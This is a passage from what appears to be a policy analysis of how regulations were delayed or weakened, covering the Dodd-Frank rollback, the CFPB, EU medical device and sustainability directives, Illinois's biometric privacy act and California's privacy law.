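The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, put part of the blame on the rollback. The review estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and that it would have faced stress tests before 2024, when its first Federal Reserve test was due. Barr also wrote that the policy change had made supervisors more hesitant. He had helped draft Dodd-Frank at the Treasury, so he was not a neutral judge of its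 rollback, but the review criticized the Federal Reserve's own staff just as strongly.

Defenders of the 2018 act reply that the older rules addressed other dangers. The stress tests of those years mostly assumed that interest rates would fall, and a bank could have met the liquidity requirement by buying more government bonds, which were losing value. Supervisors also already knew that the bank was in trouble. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks.

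So the rollback probably did not cause the losses, and nobody can show that the old rules would have prevented the run. But those rules would have given the bank several more chances to discover its problem, and given supervisors stronger grounds to insist on a remedy. Signature Bank and First Republic also failed that spring, and both had less than $250 billion in assets. Their failures add little to the case against the new threshold, because it applies to holding companies and neither bank had one.

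The Federal Reserve relaxed its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank further than the 2018 act required. The act let the Fed keep strict standards for any banking group with more than $100 billion in assets, but in 2019 the Fed chose much lighter ones for most groups below $250 billion. Congress did not change the threshold after the bank failures of 2023. In July 2023, regulators proposed that all banks with more than $100 billion in assets count losses on many of their bonds against their capital. Banks fought the wider package that included this proposal, partly with television advertisements, and there was still no final rule when Barr stepped down as the Fed's vice chair for supervision in February 2025.

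### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Dodd-Frank's drafters expected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to make enemies because it polices mortgages, credit cards and other loans. They protected it in two ways that fit Moe's theory of insulation. A president could remove its director during a five-year term only for misconduct or neglect. The bureau also drew its money from the Federal Reserve, up to 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising labour costs, so that Congress could not cut its funding in the yearly budget.

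The Supreme Court removed the first protection in 2020, when it ruled five to four that the president may dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. In May 2024 it upheld the second, the bureau's funding through the Federal Reserve, rejecting seven to two a payday lenders' trade association's argument that this funding violated the Constitution's rules on appropriations.

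The victory gave the bureau less protection than it seemed to, because the funding arrangement shields it from a hostile Congress but lets a hostile director decide how much money to request. President Trump dismissed the director, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025 and made his budget chief, Russell Vought, acting director. Vought told staff to stop nearly all work and requested no money from the Federal Reserve. Later that year the administration argued that the Federal Reserve, which was running at a loss, had no earnings from which it could lawfully pay the bureau. A federal judge disagreed, and Vought requested funds again in January 2026.

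Congress also weakened the bureau in 2025. In May it used a procedure for cancelling recent rules by simple majority to end the bureau's plan to supervise large digital payment apps. In July it lowered the bureau's funding cap from 12% to 6.5%. Republican senators had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian advised that this did not qualify for the budget procedure that let them avoid the usual 60-vote requirement.

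The bureau's employee union fought the job cuts in court. The administration at first tried to dismiss up to 90% of employees, but a district judge blocked the plan in March 2025. A year later, the Justice Department submitted a smaller plan. In June 2026, an appeals court refused to let it take effect immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). The bureau and the union then agreed to freeze mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Kate Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

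The lawsuit preserved many of the bureau's jobs, but the bureau still dropped much of its work. In December 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that the bureau had closed 83% of its open examinations of financial companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. Since adopting its new priorities, it had begun one new case, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. The bureau told the auditors that the changes were meant to reduce the burden of regulation and keep it within its legal powers, but it did not answer their questions about trends in its supervision.

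Almost 40% of the bureau's staff, 679 people, retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026. The frozen plan would cut the workforce by 67%, or 1,152 posts, which implies a starting workforce of about 1,720, close to the bureau's size before the departures. Roughly 1,040 people therefore remained in July 2026, and the plan would remove a little under half of them.

The bureau could recover some of its staff and activity, or lose more, depending on who runs it. In September 2026 a Senate committee voted along party lines to approve Brian Johnson, a former deputy director of the bureau, as its next head (Williams, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*, 2026). In early December the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, was still urging senators to confirm him (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*,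 2026). His confirmation would end the agreed freeze on layoffs. At his hearing Johnson said he had an "open mind" about how many workers the bureau needs (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*).

State attorneys general can enforce much of the same law, and some have tried to make up for the bureau's reduced enforcement. But the bureau has withdrawn from joint enforcement with the states, and consumers cannot sue under Dodd-Frank's general ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. When the bureau drops a case of that kind, the consumers harmed have to hope that a state takes it up or another law covers them.

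### How many people had to agree

Opponents of Dodd-Frank came closest to repealing large parts of it in June 2017, when the House passed a bill that would have abolished the Volcker Rule. The bill never came to a vote in the Senate, where it would have needed 60 of 100 votes. The narrower act of 2018 passed the Senate because many Democrats also wanted relief for smaller banks. Five agencies had to agree to loosen the Volcker Rule. Congress could cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding with a simple majority in each chamber, and a single acting director was able to stop most of the bureau's work.

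This fits research on lobbying, in which the side defending existing policy usually wins if its opponents need a new law. It also shows the limits of Lewis's finding that insulated agencies last longer, since the bureau has lasted but does little of what Congress created it to do.

It is uncertain how much of this the banks achieved by lobbying. They lobbied throughout, yet nearly all the weakening came in 2017–2020 and after January 2025, when a Republican president chose the regulators. A change of party explains that timing better than lobbying does. Lobbying may explain more about the content of the changes, such as why a relief act for small banks also covered a bank with $209 billion in assets.

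## European medical device and sustainability laws reopened before they fully applied

Most of the weakening of Dodd-Frank came after its rules had taken effect, but the European Union reopened two sets of rules before many of the companies they covered had to comply. These were a 2017 regulation on medical devices and a pair of directives, from 2022 and 2024, on companies' social and environmental conduct. In both cases, the EU first postponed the rules. It delayed the device rules because too few organisations were qualified to check the products. The main delay to the sustainability rules gave legislators time to exempt most companies from them.

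### The Medical Device Regulation

In March 2010 French inspectors found that the breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. Around 300,000 women in 65 countries had received the company's implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality controls. Its auditors announced their visits in advance, so the company had time to hide the industrial gel, and EU law did not require them to test the silicone.

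The Commission proposed stricter rules in 2012, and the Parliament's consumer protection committee wanted to go further. It voted 32 to none for tougher checks before sale and closer scrutiny of notified bodies, according to Citeline's *European Parliament Committee Proposes Enhanced Device Reg Reforms*. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) became law in 2017 and required notified bodies to visit factories unannounced at least once every five years. Manufacturers needed better clinical evidence and could no longer rely as easily on studies of a competitor's similar product. Much medical software needed a notified body's approval for the first time. Products already on sale got no permanent exemption, so even a hip implant with a twenty-year record needed a new certificate.

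The notified bodies also had to qualify again under the MDR. A national authority, joined by experts from the Commission and other countries, inspected each applicant, which commonly took well over a year. More than fifty notified bodies had worked under the old directives. Some never applied under the MDR, and the first to qualify did so in January 2019. By spring 2020, when the regulation was due to start applying, only about a dozen were ready to take on the increased work it required.

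Legislators moved its dates three times.

| Adopted | What moved | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Deadline for some low-risk devices to get a first certificate: from May 2020 to May 2024 | These devices had no old certificate, so the existing transition period did not cover them |
| April 2020 | Start of the whole regulation: from May 2020 to May 2021 | Authorities and manufacturers had to concentrate on the pandemic |
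| March 2023 | Expiry of old certificates: from May 2024 to December 2027 for the riskiest devices and December 2028 for the rest | Notified bodies lacked capacity, and hospitals might run short of devices |

Legislators also extended the transition for diagnostic tests, which have their own regulation, in 2022 and 2024.

The pandemic was a good reason for the 2020 delay, but it drew attention away from an existing shortage of notified bodies. A year later only about 20 had qualified. When the Commission proposed the third delay in January 2023, it reported that almost 22,800 certificates from the old system had still been valid in April 2022, and that about 17,000 of them would expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022 the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications for new certificates and issued 1,990. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, less than a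 third of the old total. A new certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. The products that would have left the market anyway could hardly account for a gap of more than 15,000 certificates.

Manufacturers were partly responsible. Notified bodies complained that many had applied late or sent incomplete files, and each postponement made waiting for the next one look sensible. The 2023 law therefore gave extra time only to companies that applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed a contract with one by September 2024. By October 2024 the notified bodies, now about 50, had received roughly 28,000 applications and issued roughly 10,000 certificates.

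The delays also had a downside for patients. Some devices can stay on sale until December 2028, almost nineteen years after the French inspection, with certificates issued under the system that failed to detect the industrial silicone.

### From more time to fewer checks

Complaints continued despite the extra time. Euronews (2024) reported that in October 2024 the Parliament asked the Commission for a systematic revision of the device rules, with an impact assessment. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, had wanted a September 2025 deadline for that assessment. The Socialist S&D Group said it had fought off EPP calls to abolish periodic certificate renewal without first assessing the effects.

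Fourteen months later, the Commission proposed to end the fixed five-year renewal cycle (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). Its proposal of 16 December 2025 would also simplify the rules on clinical evidence and reduce the role of notified bodies (Crowell & Moring, *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules*, 2025). The Commission expected savings of €3.3 billion a year (EU Reporter, *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules*, 2025).

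The Commission had evaluated the existing rules in 2024 and 2025. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a summary for the Parliament's research service, reports that the evaluation found the rules had caused unnecessary costs and bottlenecks and had delayed patients' access to devices. But the Commission did not do the impact assessment the Parliament had requested. According to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, an assessment "was not deemed necessary" because the law's key features would stay the same. That reason is weak because the regulation grew out of a failure of independent checking, and the proposal changes how often independent checks happen.

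How far the proposal weakens the MDR is debatable. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes to risk classes modest, since almost all medical software would still need a notified body. It also predicts little relief for manufacturers that want to rely on data from a similar product. National governments broadly welcomed the plan, but the Council of the EU recorded that several were cautious about the combined effect of many simplifications. Several also feared that lower fees for small manufacturers would threaten the finances of notified bodies, some of which are small companies themselves. Any resulting closures would worsen the shortage that the reform is meant to relieve.

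The Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026 and kept most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Health ministers agreed the Council's position on 8 December, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). As of mid-December, the full Parliament was due to vote in early 2027, and the Parliament and the Council still had to negotiate a common text.

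Lobbying continued on both sides. The German testing companies' association, TÜV-Verband, warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The pharmaceutical trade association Pharma Deutschland objected in *MDR-Reform* that the governments' version still required companies to renew certificates. Testing companies earn money from certification, so the MDR has given at least one organised group a reason to defend it, as policy feedback theory would predict.

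### The sustainability directives

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of 2022 requires large companies to report on their environmental and social impacts and their governance. The reports must follow common standards and be independently checked, as White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned* explains. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) of 2024 requires companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and among their suppliers, and to try to prevent or end them. In its original form, the directive also let victims sue for damages under common EU rules.

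Both directives were to apply to companies in stages. About 11,700 companies already covered by an older reporting law were due to publish their first CSRD reports in 2025, and the Commission expected almost 50,000 to report eventually. The due diligence duties were to start in July 2027 for companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and extend to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover by July 2029.

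Seventeen of the 27 national governments had already slowed the reporting rules by missing the July 2024 deadline for putting the CSRD fully into national law. Germany was one of them, so companies there had no national legal duty to publish the new reports. The European elections of June 2024 moved the Parliament to the right. That September Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, named the two directives as a major source of regulatory burden in a report on Europe's weak competitiveness. In November national leaders called for a "simplification revolution".

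On 26 February 2025 the Commission published Omnibus I, the first of ten omnibus packages it proposed that year. One bill postponed sustainability reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started, and the first due diligence duties by one year. A second bill covered fewer companies and required less of them. The Parliament approved the delay on 3 April by 531 votes to 69, and the Council followed on 14 April, less than seven weeks after the proposal.

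Agreement on the cuts took much longer. In October 2025 the Parliament narrowly rejected a compromise between the centrist groups, and in November the EPP won a majority for deeper cuts with votes from parties to its right. The Parliament approved the final text on 16 December and the Council on 24 February 2026, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting: size of company | At least two of: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million in assets | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover |
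| Reporting: number of companies | Almost 50,000 | About 6,000 |
| Due diligence: size of company | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion turnover |
| Due diligence: number of companies | About 6,000 in the EU and 900 outside it | Roughly 1,000 to 1,500 |

The numbers of companies are estimates. The new reporting threshold for EU companies is the one the due diligence directive originally used, and the Commission had estimated that about 6,000 EU companies were above it. The CSRD has therefore lost nearly 90% of the companies it was meant to cover. The new due diligence threshold is the one from the first stage of the original timetable, so legislators in effect kept that stage and cancelled the later ones.

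Besides narrowing the due diligence directive's scope, legislators removed the common EU rules on suing for damages and the duty to adopt a climate plan. They also deleted a clause under which the EU might later have extended the duties to financial services, and postponed the directive by another year, as CMS's *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD* (2026) reports. One change directly helped small companies, whose large customers had been sending them long questionnaires to fill gaps in their own reports. Suppliers with up to 1,000 employees may now refuse requests that go beyond a set limit, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

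### Who lobbied, and how the Commission prepared the cuts

BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, and its German and French members pressed for cuts. ExxonMobil campaigned for the repeal of the due diligence directive, and the governments of the United States and Qatar warned that it could disrupt gas supplies to Europe. In May 2025, Friedrich Merz and Emmanuel Macron, the leaders of Germany and France, both called for the directive to be abolished.

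In January 2025 some large companies, including Nestlé, Unilever, Mars and Ferrero, asked the Commission not to reopen rules they had already spent money preparing for. More than 160 investors made a similar appeal in February. Policy feedback produces defenders of this kind, but there had been little time for this to happen with the CSRD. Only the first group of companies had begun to report, and tens of thousands of others could still avoid most of the cost if the law changed quickly.

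The Commission prepared Omnibus I in a hurry. It held no public consultation, and most of the guests at its closed meeting in early February 2025 came from companies and business associations. In April the environmental law group ClientEarth and its partners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. They objected that the Commission had held no proper consultation and carried out no comprehensive impact assessment.

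In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in a decision that also covered urgent proposals on farming and migrant smuggling. The Commission had not justified the urgency, according to MLex's *EU commission mishandled urgent sustainability simplification rules, Ombudswoman says* (2025). Its departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft, instead of the usual minimum of ten working days. It was also unclear how the Commission had checked the proposal against the EU's climate goals, according to ESG News' *EU Watchdog Criticizes Commission for Fast Tracking Cuts to Sustainability Rules*.

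The Commission argued that its internal rules on preparing laws are not legally binding. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, did not accept this as an excuse, and stated in *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* (2025) that EU institutions should follow the rules they set for themselves. But the Ombudsman can only make recommendations. The Parliament approved the cuts three weeks after the finding, and the Commission did not respond until February 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*. The Council gave final approval that month.

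### What an observer could have seen at the time

The April 2025 delay to the sustainability rules was meant to spare companies from preparing for duties that a separate bill might remove. The Commission said so openly, and it had published that bill on the same day as the proposed delay. By contrast, the 2023 delay to the medical device rules came with no proposal to cut them.

The reasons for reopening the device rules were also easier for outsiders to check than those for the sustainability rules. Anyone could compare the number of device certificates about to expire with the number that notified bodies were issuing. There was no similar queue for sustainability reports. Auditors and companies complained of too little time, but the first companies still published reports in early 2025.

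The conditions attached to the extra time may be the most useful sign, because they are written into the law. A device manufacturer that did nothing by May 2024 lost the extension. The 2025 law set no conditions for the companies it relieved, so those that had stopped preparing ended up better off than those that had continued. Support for the delay from outside the industry also mattered. Doctors had warned that specialised devices, such as catheters for newborn babies with heart defects, were disappearing from the market. Unions and human rights groups, which speak for many of the people the due diligence directive was meant to protect, opposed reopening it.

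These signs would have been less helpful at the first postponements. Legislators justified the April 2020 device delay by the pandemic and attached no conditions. The sustainability rules also had an earlier, little-noticed delay in April 2024, when legislators allowed two more years to write industry-specific reporting standards so that companies could concentrate on the general ones. That sounded reasonable, and no cut in scope was under discussion. Omnibus I later dropped the industry standards altogether.

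Delaying a rule can make it easier to reopen, even when the delay is justified. The extensions meant that the MDR was still not fully in force when a new Parliament and a Commission committed to simplification took office, and they were able to reopen it. The shortage of notified bodies was then used to argue for fewer checks, although their number had grown from about a dozen to about 50. Ending routine renewals would reduce the remaining backlog, but approving more notified bodies would also reduce it while keeping the checks in place.

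### The argument that both laws were unworkable

Companies and governments reply that they were repairing laws that could not work as written. For the MDR, much of the evidence supports them. Elaine Gemmell, of the Scottish organisation InnoScot Health, argues in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification* (2026) that backlogs, high costs and inconsistent interpretation between countries are affecting patients' access to devices. The Council of the EU reports that critical devices left the market once the new rules applied, and that longer transition periods did not solve the underlying problems. Patients can be harmed when a safety rule removes a safe device that has no substitute.

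The case is weaker for the sustainability directives, but it has some merit. The first reporting standards contained more than 1,000 items of information, and a company with 300 employees might have had nobody trained to collect them. Governments also argued that simpler rules would make European companies more competitive, and the Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* (2026) gives this reason.

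A shorter report would have removed much of this burden. In December 2025 EFRAG, the body that drafts the standards, recommended cutting the number of mandatory items by 61%. Legislators also exempted most companies from reporting. Because a company now has to exceed both the turnover and employee limits, a commodity trader with €10 billion in turnover and 900 employees does not have to report under the CSRD, although it could easily afford to. An impact assessment could have compared this exemption with a shorter report for medium-sized companies.

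## Privacy laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's 2008 privacy law relies on private lawsuits instead of an agency. No single official can therefore block most of its enforcement, as an acting director could at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In 2020, California voters protected their state's privacy law by restricting how legislators may amend it. Both laws have kept most of their force, but companies have won a large cut in damages in Illinois and narrower agency rules in California.

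### The right to sue in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of a person's eyes, hands or face. Before collecting this data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. It also needs consent to pass the data on. Unlike a stolen card number, a stolen fingerprint can't be replaced. Legislators acted after Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay by fingerprint, went bankrupt and left customers wondering who would get its database.

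Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. Plaintiffs whose actual losses are greater can claim those instead, and the company may have to pay their lawyers. This private right of action helps to overcome the problem Olson described, that large groups struggle to organise. Few people would sue over a fingerprint scan if they had to prove a financial loss. With fixed damages, a law firm can combine thousands of claims in one class action and earn a fee from it.

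The act attracted few lawsuits until 2015, when lawyers sued Facebook for identifying faces in users' photographs. Companies argued that plaintiffs had to show some harm beyond the lack of consent. The test case was *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019). Six Flags, an amusement park company, had taken 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach's thumbprint when he collected a season pass on a school trip. All seven justices of the Illinois Supreme Court sided with him. They reasoned that lawsuits are the act's only means of enforcement, so requiring people to wait for a measurable injury would defeat its purpose of preventing one.

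Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million, the largest settlement under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, and about 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each. The company shut down its face recognition system the next year. Google agreed to pay $100 million in 2022 over its photo service, and TikTok agreed to pay $92 million in a case that also involved other privacy laws.

### One violation or hundreds

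The court had not yet decided how to count violations. Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain White Castle, which made employees scan a fingerprint to use a computer or see their pay. The company did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the act took effect. It argued that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once, at the first scan, and that she had therefore sued too late. Cothron replied that the system captured her print again at each scan to compare it with the stored copy.

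In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled four to three that a company violates the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act each time it scans an employee's fingerprint without consent, and again each time it sends the scan to an outside company that checks it. White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former employees. The majority replied that the act's wording was clear and that trial judges could award less, but it also suggested that legislators reconsider the damages.

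Suppose an employee scans a fingerprint once a day on 250 working days in a year, and the employer never obtained consent. The table shows the most a court could award for that year under the 2023 ruling and under an amendment Illinois adopted in August 2024.

| Violation | Under the 2023 ruling | Under the 2024 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent, scans kept within the company | $250,000 | $1,000 |
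| Reckless or intentional, scans kept within the company | $1,250,000 | $5,000 |
| Negligent, each scan also sent to one outside company | $500,000 | $2,000 |
| Reckless or intentional, each scan also sent to one outside company | $2,500,000 | $10,000 |

A business with 50 such employees could have owed $12.5 million for negligently collecting their prints, even if it never shared them. Under the amendment, it could owe $50,000.

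The dissenting justices in Cothron's case emphasized the effect on small employers. They described a company with 100 workers that gets consent from 95 in time, while the other five use the time clock for a week before signing. At four scans a day, those five would be owed $100,000. The dissenters added that employees would gain by waiting to sue while violations accumulated. A company that deliberately sold someone's fingerprint could owe $5,000, far less than an employer might owe for carelessly collecting fingerprints through a time clock.

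This is a convincing case against counting every scan, though companies paid far less than the theoretical totals. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per employee. A jury found that the railway BNSF had violated the rights of 45,600 truck drivers, and the judge set damages at $228 million, or $5,000 each. The judge later withdrew that award, and BNSF settled for $75 million. But a small company could not count on a lenient judge, so the threat of a ruinous award gave it a strong reason to settle even a weak claim.

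Business groups also argued that the act had little harm to prevent. They told the court that no plaintiff in the more than 1,700 cases filed since 2019 had alleged a data breach or identity theft. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a victim may never learn where a thief got a fingerprint. Complying with the act also costs little. An employer mostly needs to give clear notice and get a signed form, which White Castle had ten years to do.

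### What opponents of the act tried and what they got

Companies had been trying to change the act since the first large lawsuits. A 2016 proposal would have excluded scans made from photographs, which would have weakened the case against Facebook, and a 2019 bill would have removed the right to sue. Later bills would have limited damages. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2252*, introduced in the 2023–2024 session, would have capped the award for a reckless or intentional violation at twice a person's actual losses. Most plaintiffs cannot prove any loss, so they would have received nothing.

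That bill would also have exempted employers whose union contracts contained their own rules on biometric data. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5374* had included a very similar exemption several years earlier, and *HB4686* proposed it again in the same session as HB2252, but all these attempts failed.

The amendment that passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769*, is much narrower. A person can recover only once if a company repeatedly collects the same data by the same method, and only once per recipient if the company repeatedly shares that data. The amendment also accepts electronic signatures as consent. It does not change the $1,000 and $5,000 damages, the duty to get consent or the right to sue, and it does not exempt small companies.

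Lawyers hurried to file cases while the bill awaited the governor's signature, hoping the old way of counting would still apply to lawsuits already in court, according to Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026). Three federal trial judges agreed that it did. In September 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked the Seventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, to apply the limit to pending cases.

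In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled that the 2024 amendment limiting damages under BIPA, Illinois's biometric privacy law, applies to pending cases. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the amendment changed the section on remedies but not the section on companies' duties. Illinois courts generally apply changes in remedies to pending cases. One plaintiff had been seeking up to $7.5 million, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), which adds that the ruling does not bind Illinois state courts.

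The 2024 amendment to Illinois's biometric privacy law seems to have corrected the law more than weakened it. The Illinois Supreme Court had invited legislators to review the damages, and they stopped damages from multiplying with each scan, a rule that had been settled law for only eighteen months. Companies still have to get consent, and a class action by thousands of employees can still cost millions. But an employer that has already scanned its workers' fingerprints without consent now adds little to its potential damages by continuing, except when it hires new people. A court can order the employer to stop, but only if someone requests it.

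### Why the Illinois act lasted

Individuals enforce BIPA by suing, so its opponents could not weaken it by cutting an agency's budget or replacing its director. They needed a new law, which organised supporters could block at several stages. Trial lawyers earn fees from BIPA cases, and their national association backed Cothron in court, as did employment and privacy groups. The right to sue had given these lawyers a reason to defend the act, much as the Medical Device Regulation gave testing companies a reason to defend certification.

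Texas shows what can happen when individuals cannot sue. It passed a similar law in 2009, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The first lawsuit came in 2022. Two years later Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid $1.4 billion to settle it, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois. A public enforcer can recover more money in a single case than private lawyers. But although the text of the Texas law had not changed, for thirteen years companies could break it with little to fear.

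Party politics may also explain BIPA's survival. Democrats have controlled both chambers of the Illinois legislature since 2003, so there has been no change of majority, which usually comes before a repeal. A private right of action might protect a law less well where legislators dislike trial lawyers.

The right to sue has also made similar laws harder to pass. About twenty states have adopted general privacy laws, but none lets individuals sue over most violations. Vermont's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 partly because it would have allowed such suits against some companies. BIPA's large settlements gave companies in other states an example to show legislators.

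### How California voters restricted later amendments

California's law began with Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who paid for a campaign to put a privacy measure on the November 2018 ballot. He contributed $3 million, of which the campaign spent $1.63 million collecting signatures, according to IVN, a news site that covers elections. Technology companies opposed the measure, but they had a reason to prefer a law passed by the legislature, because it would be easier to weaken later. California's constitution bars legislators from changing a law that voters have passed by initiative unless the voters approve the change or the initiative allows it.

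Mactaggart agreed to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law in time. Legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, about a week after publishing the final deal. The act lets people find out what data a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Unlike BIPA, it allows individuals to sue only over certain data breaches. It also exempts many small companies.

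The companies soon sought changes. In 2019 legislators temporarily exempted most data about employees, and supporters of stronger rules began to fear that the compromise would not last. Mactaggart went back to the voters with a second measure, Proposition 24, to make sure "they can't undo the act". It passed in November 2020 with 56.23% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*.

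Proposition 24 strengthened California's privacy law and lets legislators amend it by a simple majority with the governor's signature. But any amendment must be "consistent with and further the purpose and intent" of the measure, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 25. Amendment*. The measure's main stated purpose is to further protect consumers' rights, including their right to privacy. Its sponsor, Californians for Consumer Privacy, described this in *Yes, Prop 24 Can Be Amended to Further Enhance Privacy* as a "one-way ratchet" that lets legislators strengthen privacy but not weaken it.

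Such a limit on amendments works only if courts enforce it, and California's courts have. In 1988 voters put insurance rates under state control through an initiative with a similar limit. The legislature later exempted companies that sell surety bonds, which guarantee that a contractor will finish a job. The California Supreme Court struck down that exemption in 1995 because it did not further the initiative's purpose.

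Proposition 24 restricts amendments that would weaken privacy, but it also instructs the state to strengthen privacy "while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation". The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) quoted that passage in its objections to draft rules. A company could use the same words to defend an amendment that reduced its costs, although it would still have to explain how the change protected consumers.

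The measure also strengthened the law's protection by letting the exemption for employee data expire in January 2023. Employers wanted to keep the exemption and needed a new law to extend it, but the 2022 legislative session ended without one. A permanent exemption would also have been open to challenge in court. Legislators have meanwhile added protections, including a 2023 act that required the state to build a website where residents can use a single request to ask every registered data broker, a company that trades in personal data, to delete their information.

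Voter approval protects California's privacy law but not its frontier AI law, which is an ordinary statute. Congress could still override the privacy law with a federal one.

### An agency with guaranteed money

Proposition 24 created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write detailed rules and fine companies that break the law. The measure gives the agency $10 million a year from the state budget, adjusted for the cost of living. Legislators can add money, but they would have difficulty arguing that a cut furthers privacy. This funding is more secure than that of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose funding cap Congress lowered with a simple majority.

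A five-member board runs the agency. The governor appoints two members, including the chair, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint the others, so no single official can take control of the board. But the officials who appoint members can also remove them, which makes the board less independent than its guaranteed budget suggests.

The measure required the agency to finish its rules by July 2022, but the agency did not finalize the first batch until March 2023, and that batch left out automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. CalChamber sued, arguing that companies should have a full year to prepare, and a judge postponed enforcement of the first batch until March 2024. An appeals court reversed that decision in February 2024, the month before the postponement was due to end.

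### The rules on automated decisions

The voters had told the agency to write rules that let people learn about automated decisions and opt out of them. Its draft covered software that makes a decision alone and software that substantially helps a person make one. Employers might have had to explain a program that ranked job applicants even if a manager chose whom to hire. The agency opened formal consultation in November 2024. Mactaggart, by then a board member, cast the only vote against doing so because he thought the draft reached too far.

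Most of the opposition concerned cost. The California Department of Finance (2024) recorded an estimate that the whole package would cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, or about $67,000 each, and $1.0 billion a year afterwards. CalChamber cited still larger figures in *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*, including 126,000 lost jobs by 2030. It also argued that voters had never authorised the agency to regulate artificial intelligence. Some legislators asked the agency to scale back its plans, as did Governor Gavin Newsom in April 2025.

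The board agreed to a much narrower draft on 1 May. The draft eased the audit requirements and, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), removed the provisions specific to artificial intelligence. The rules on automated decisions no longer covered software that only helps a person decide, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

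| Agency's estimate of the cost to businesses | Earlier draft | Narrowed draft |
|---|---|---|
| First year | $3.5 billion | About $1.25 billion |
| Ten years | $9.725 billion | $4.835 billion |

The ten-year figures come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). They don't exactly match the 2024 estimate, in which a first year at $3.5 billion and nine more at $1.0 billion would total $12.5 billion. The agency probably changed its assumptions or gave less weight to later costs. CalChamber put the ten-year cost at $14 billion, citing the agency's own study. The package was expensive by all these estimates, but they are a poor basis for judging its exact cost or the value of the privacy people would gain.

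In a second consultation, estate agents told the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) that the narrowed rules still imposed heavy burdens on housing and lending. Privacy advocates also submitted comments. The board adopted the May version unchanged in July. CalChamber complained that the board had ignored the governor and about two dozen legislators, but did not mention how much the board had already conceded.

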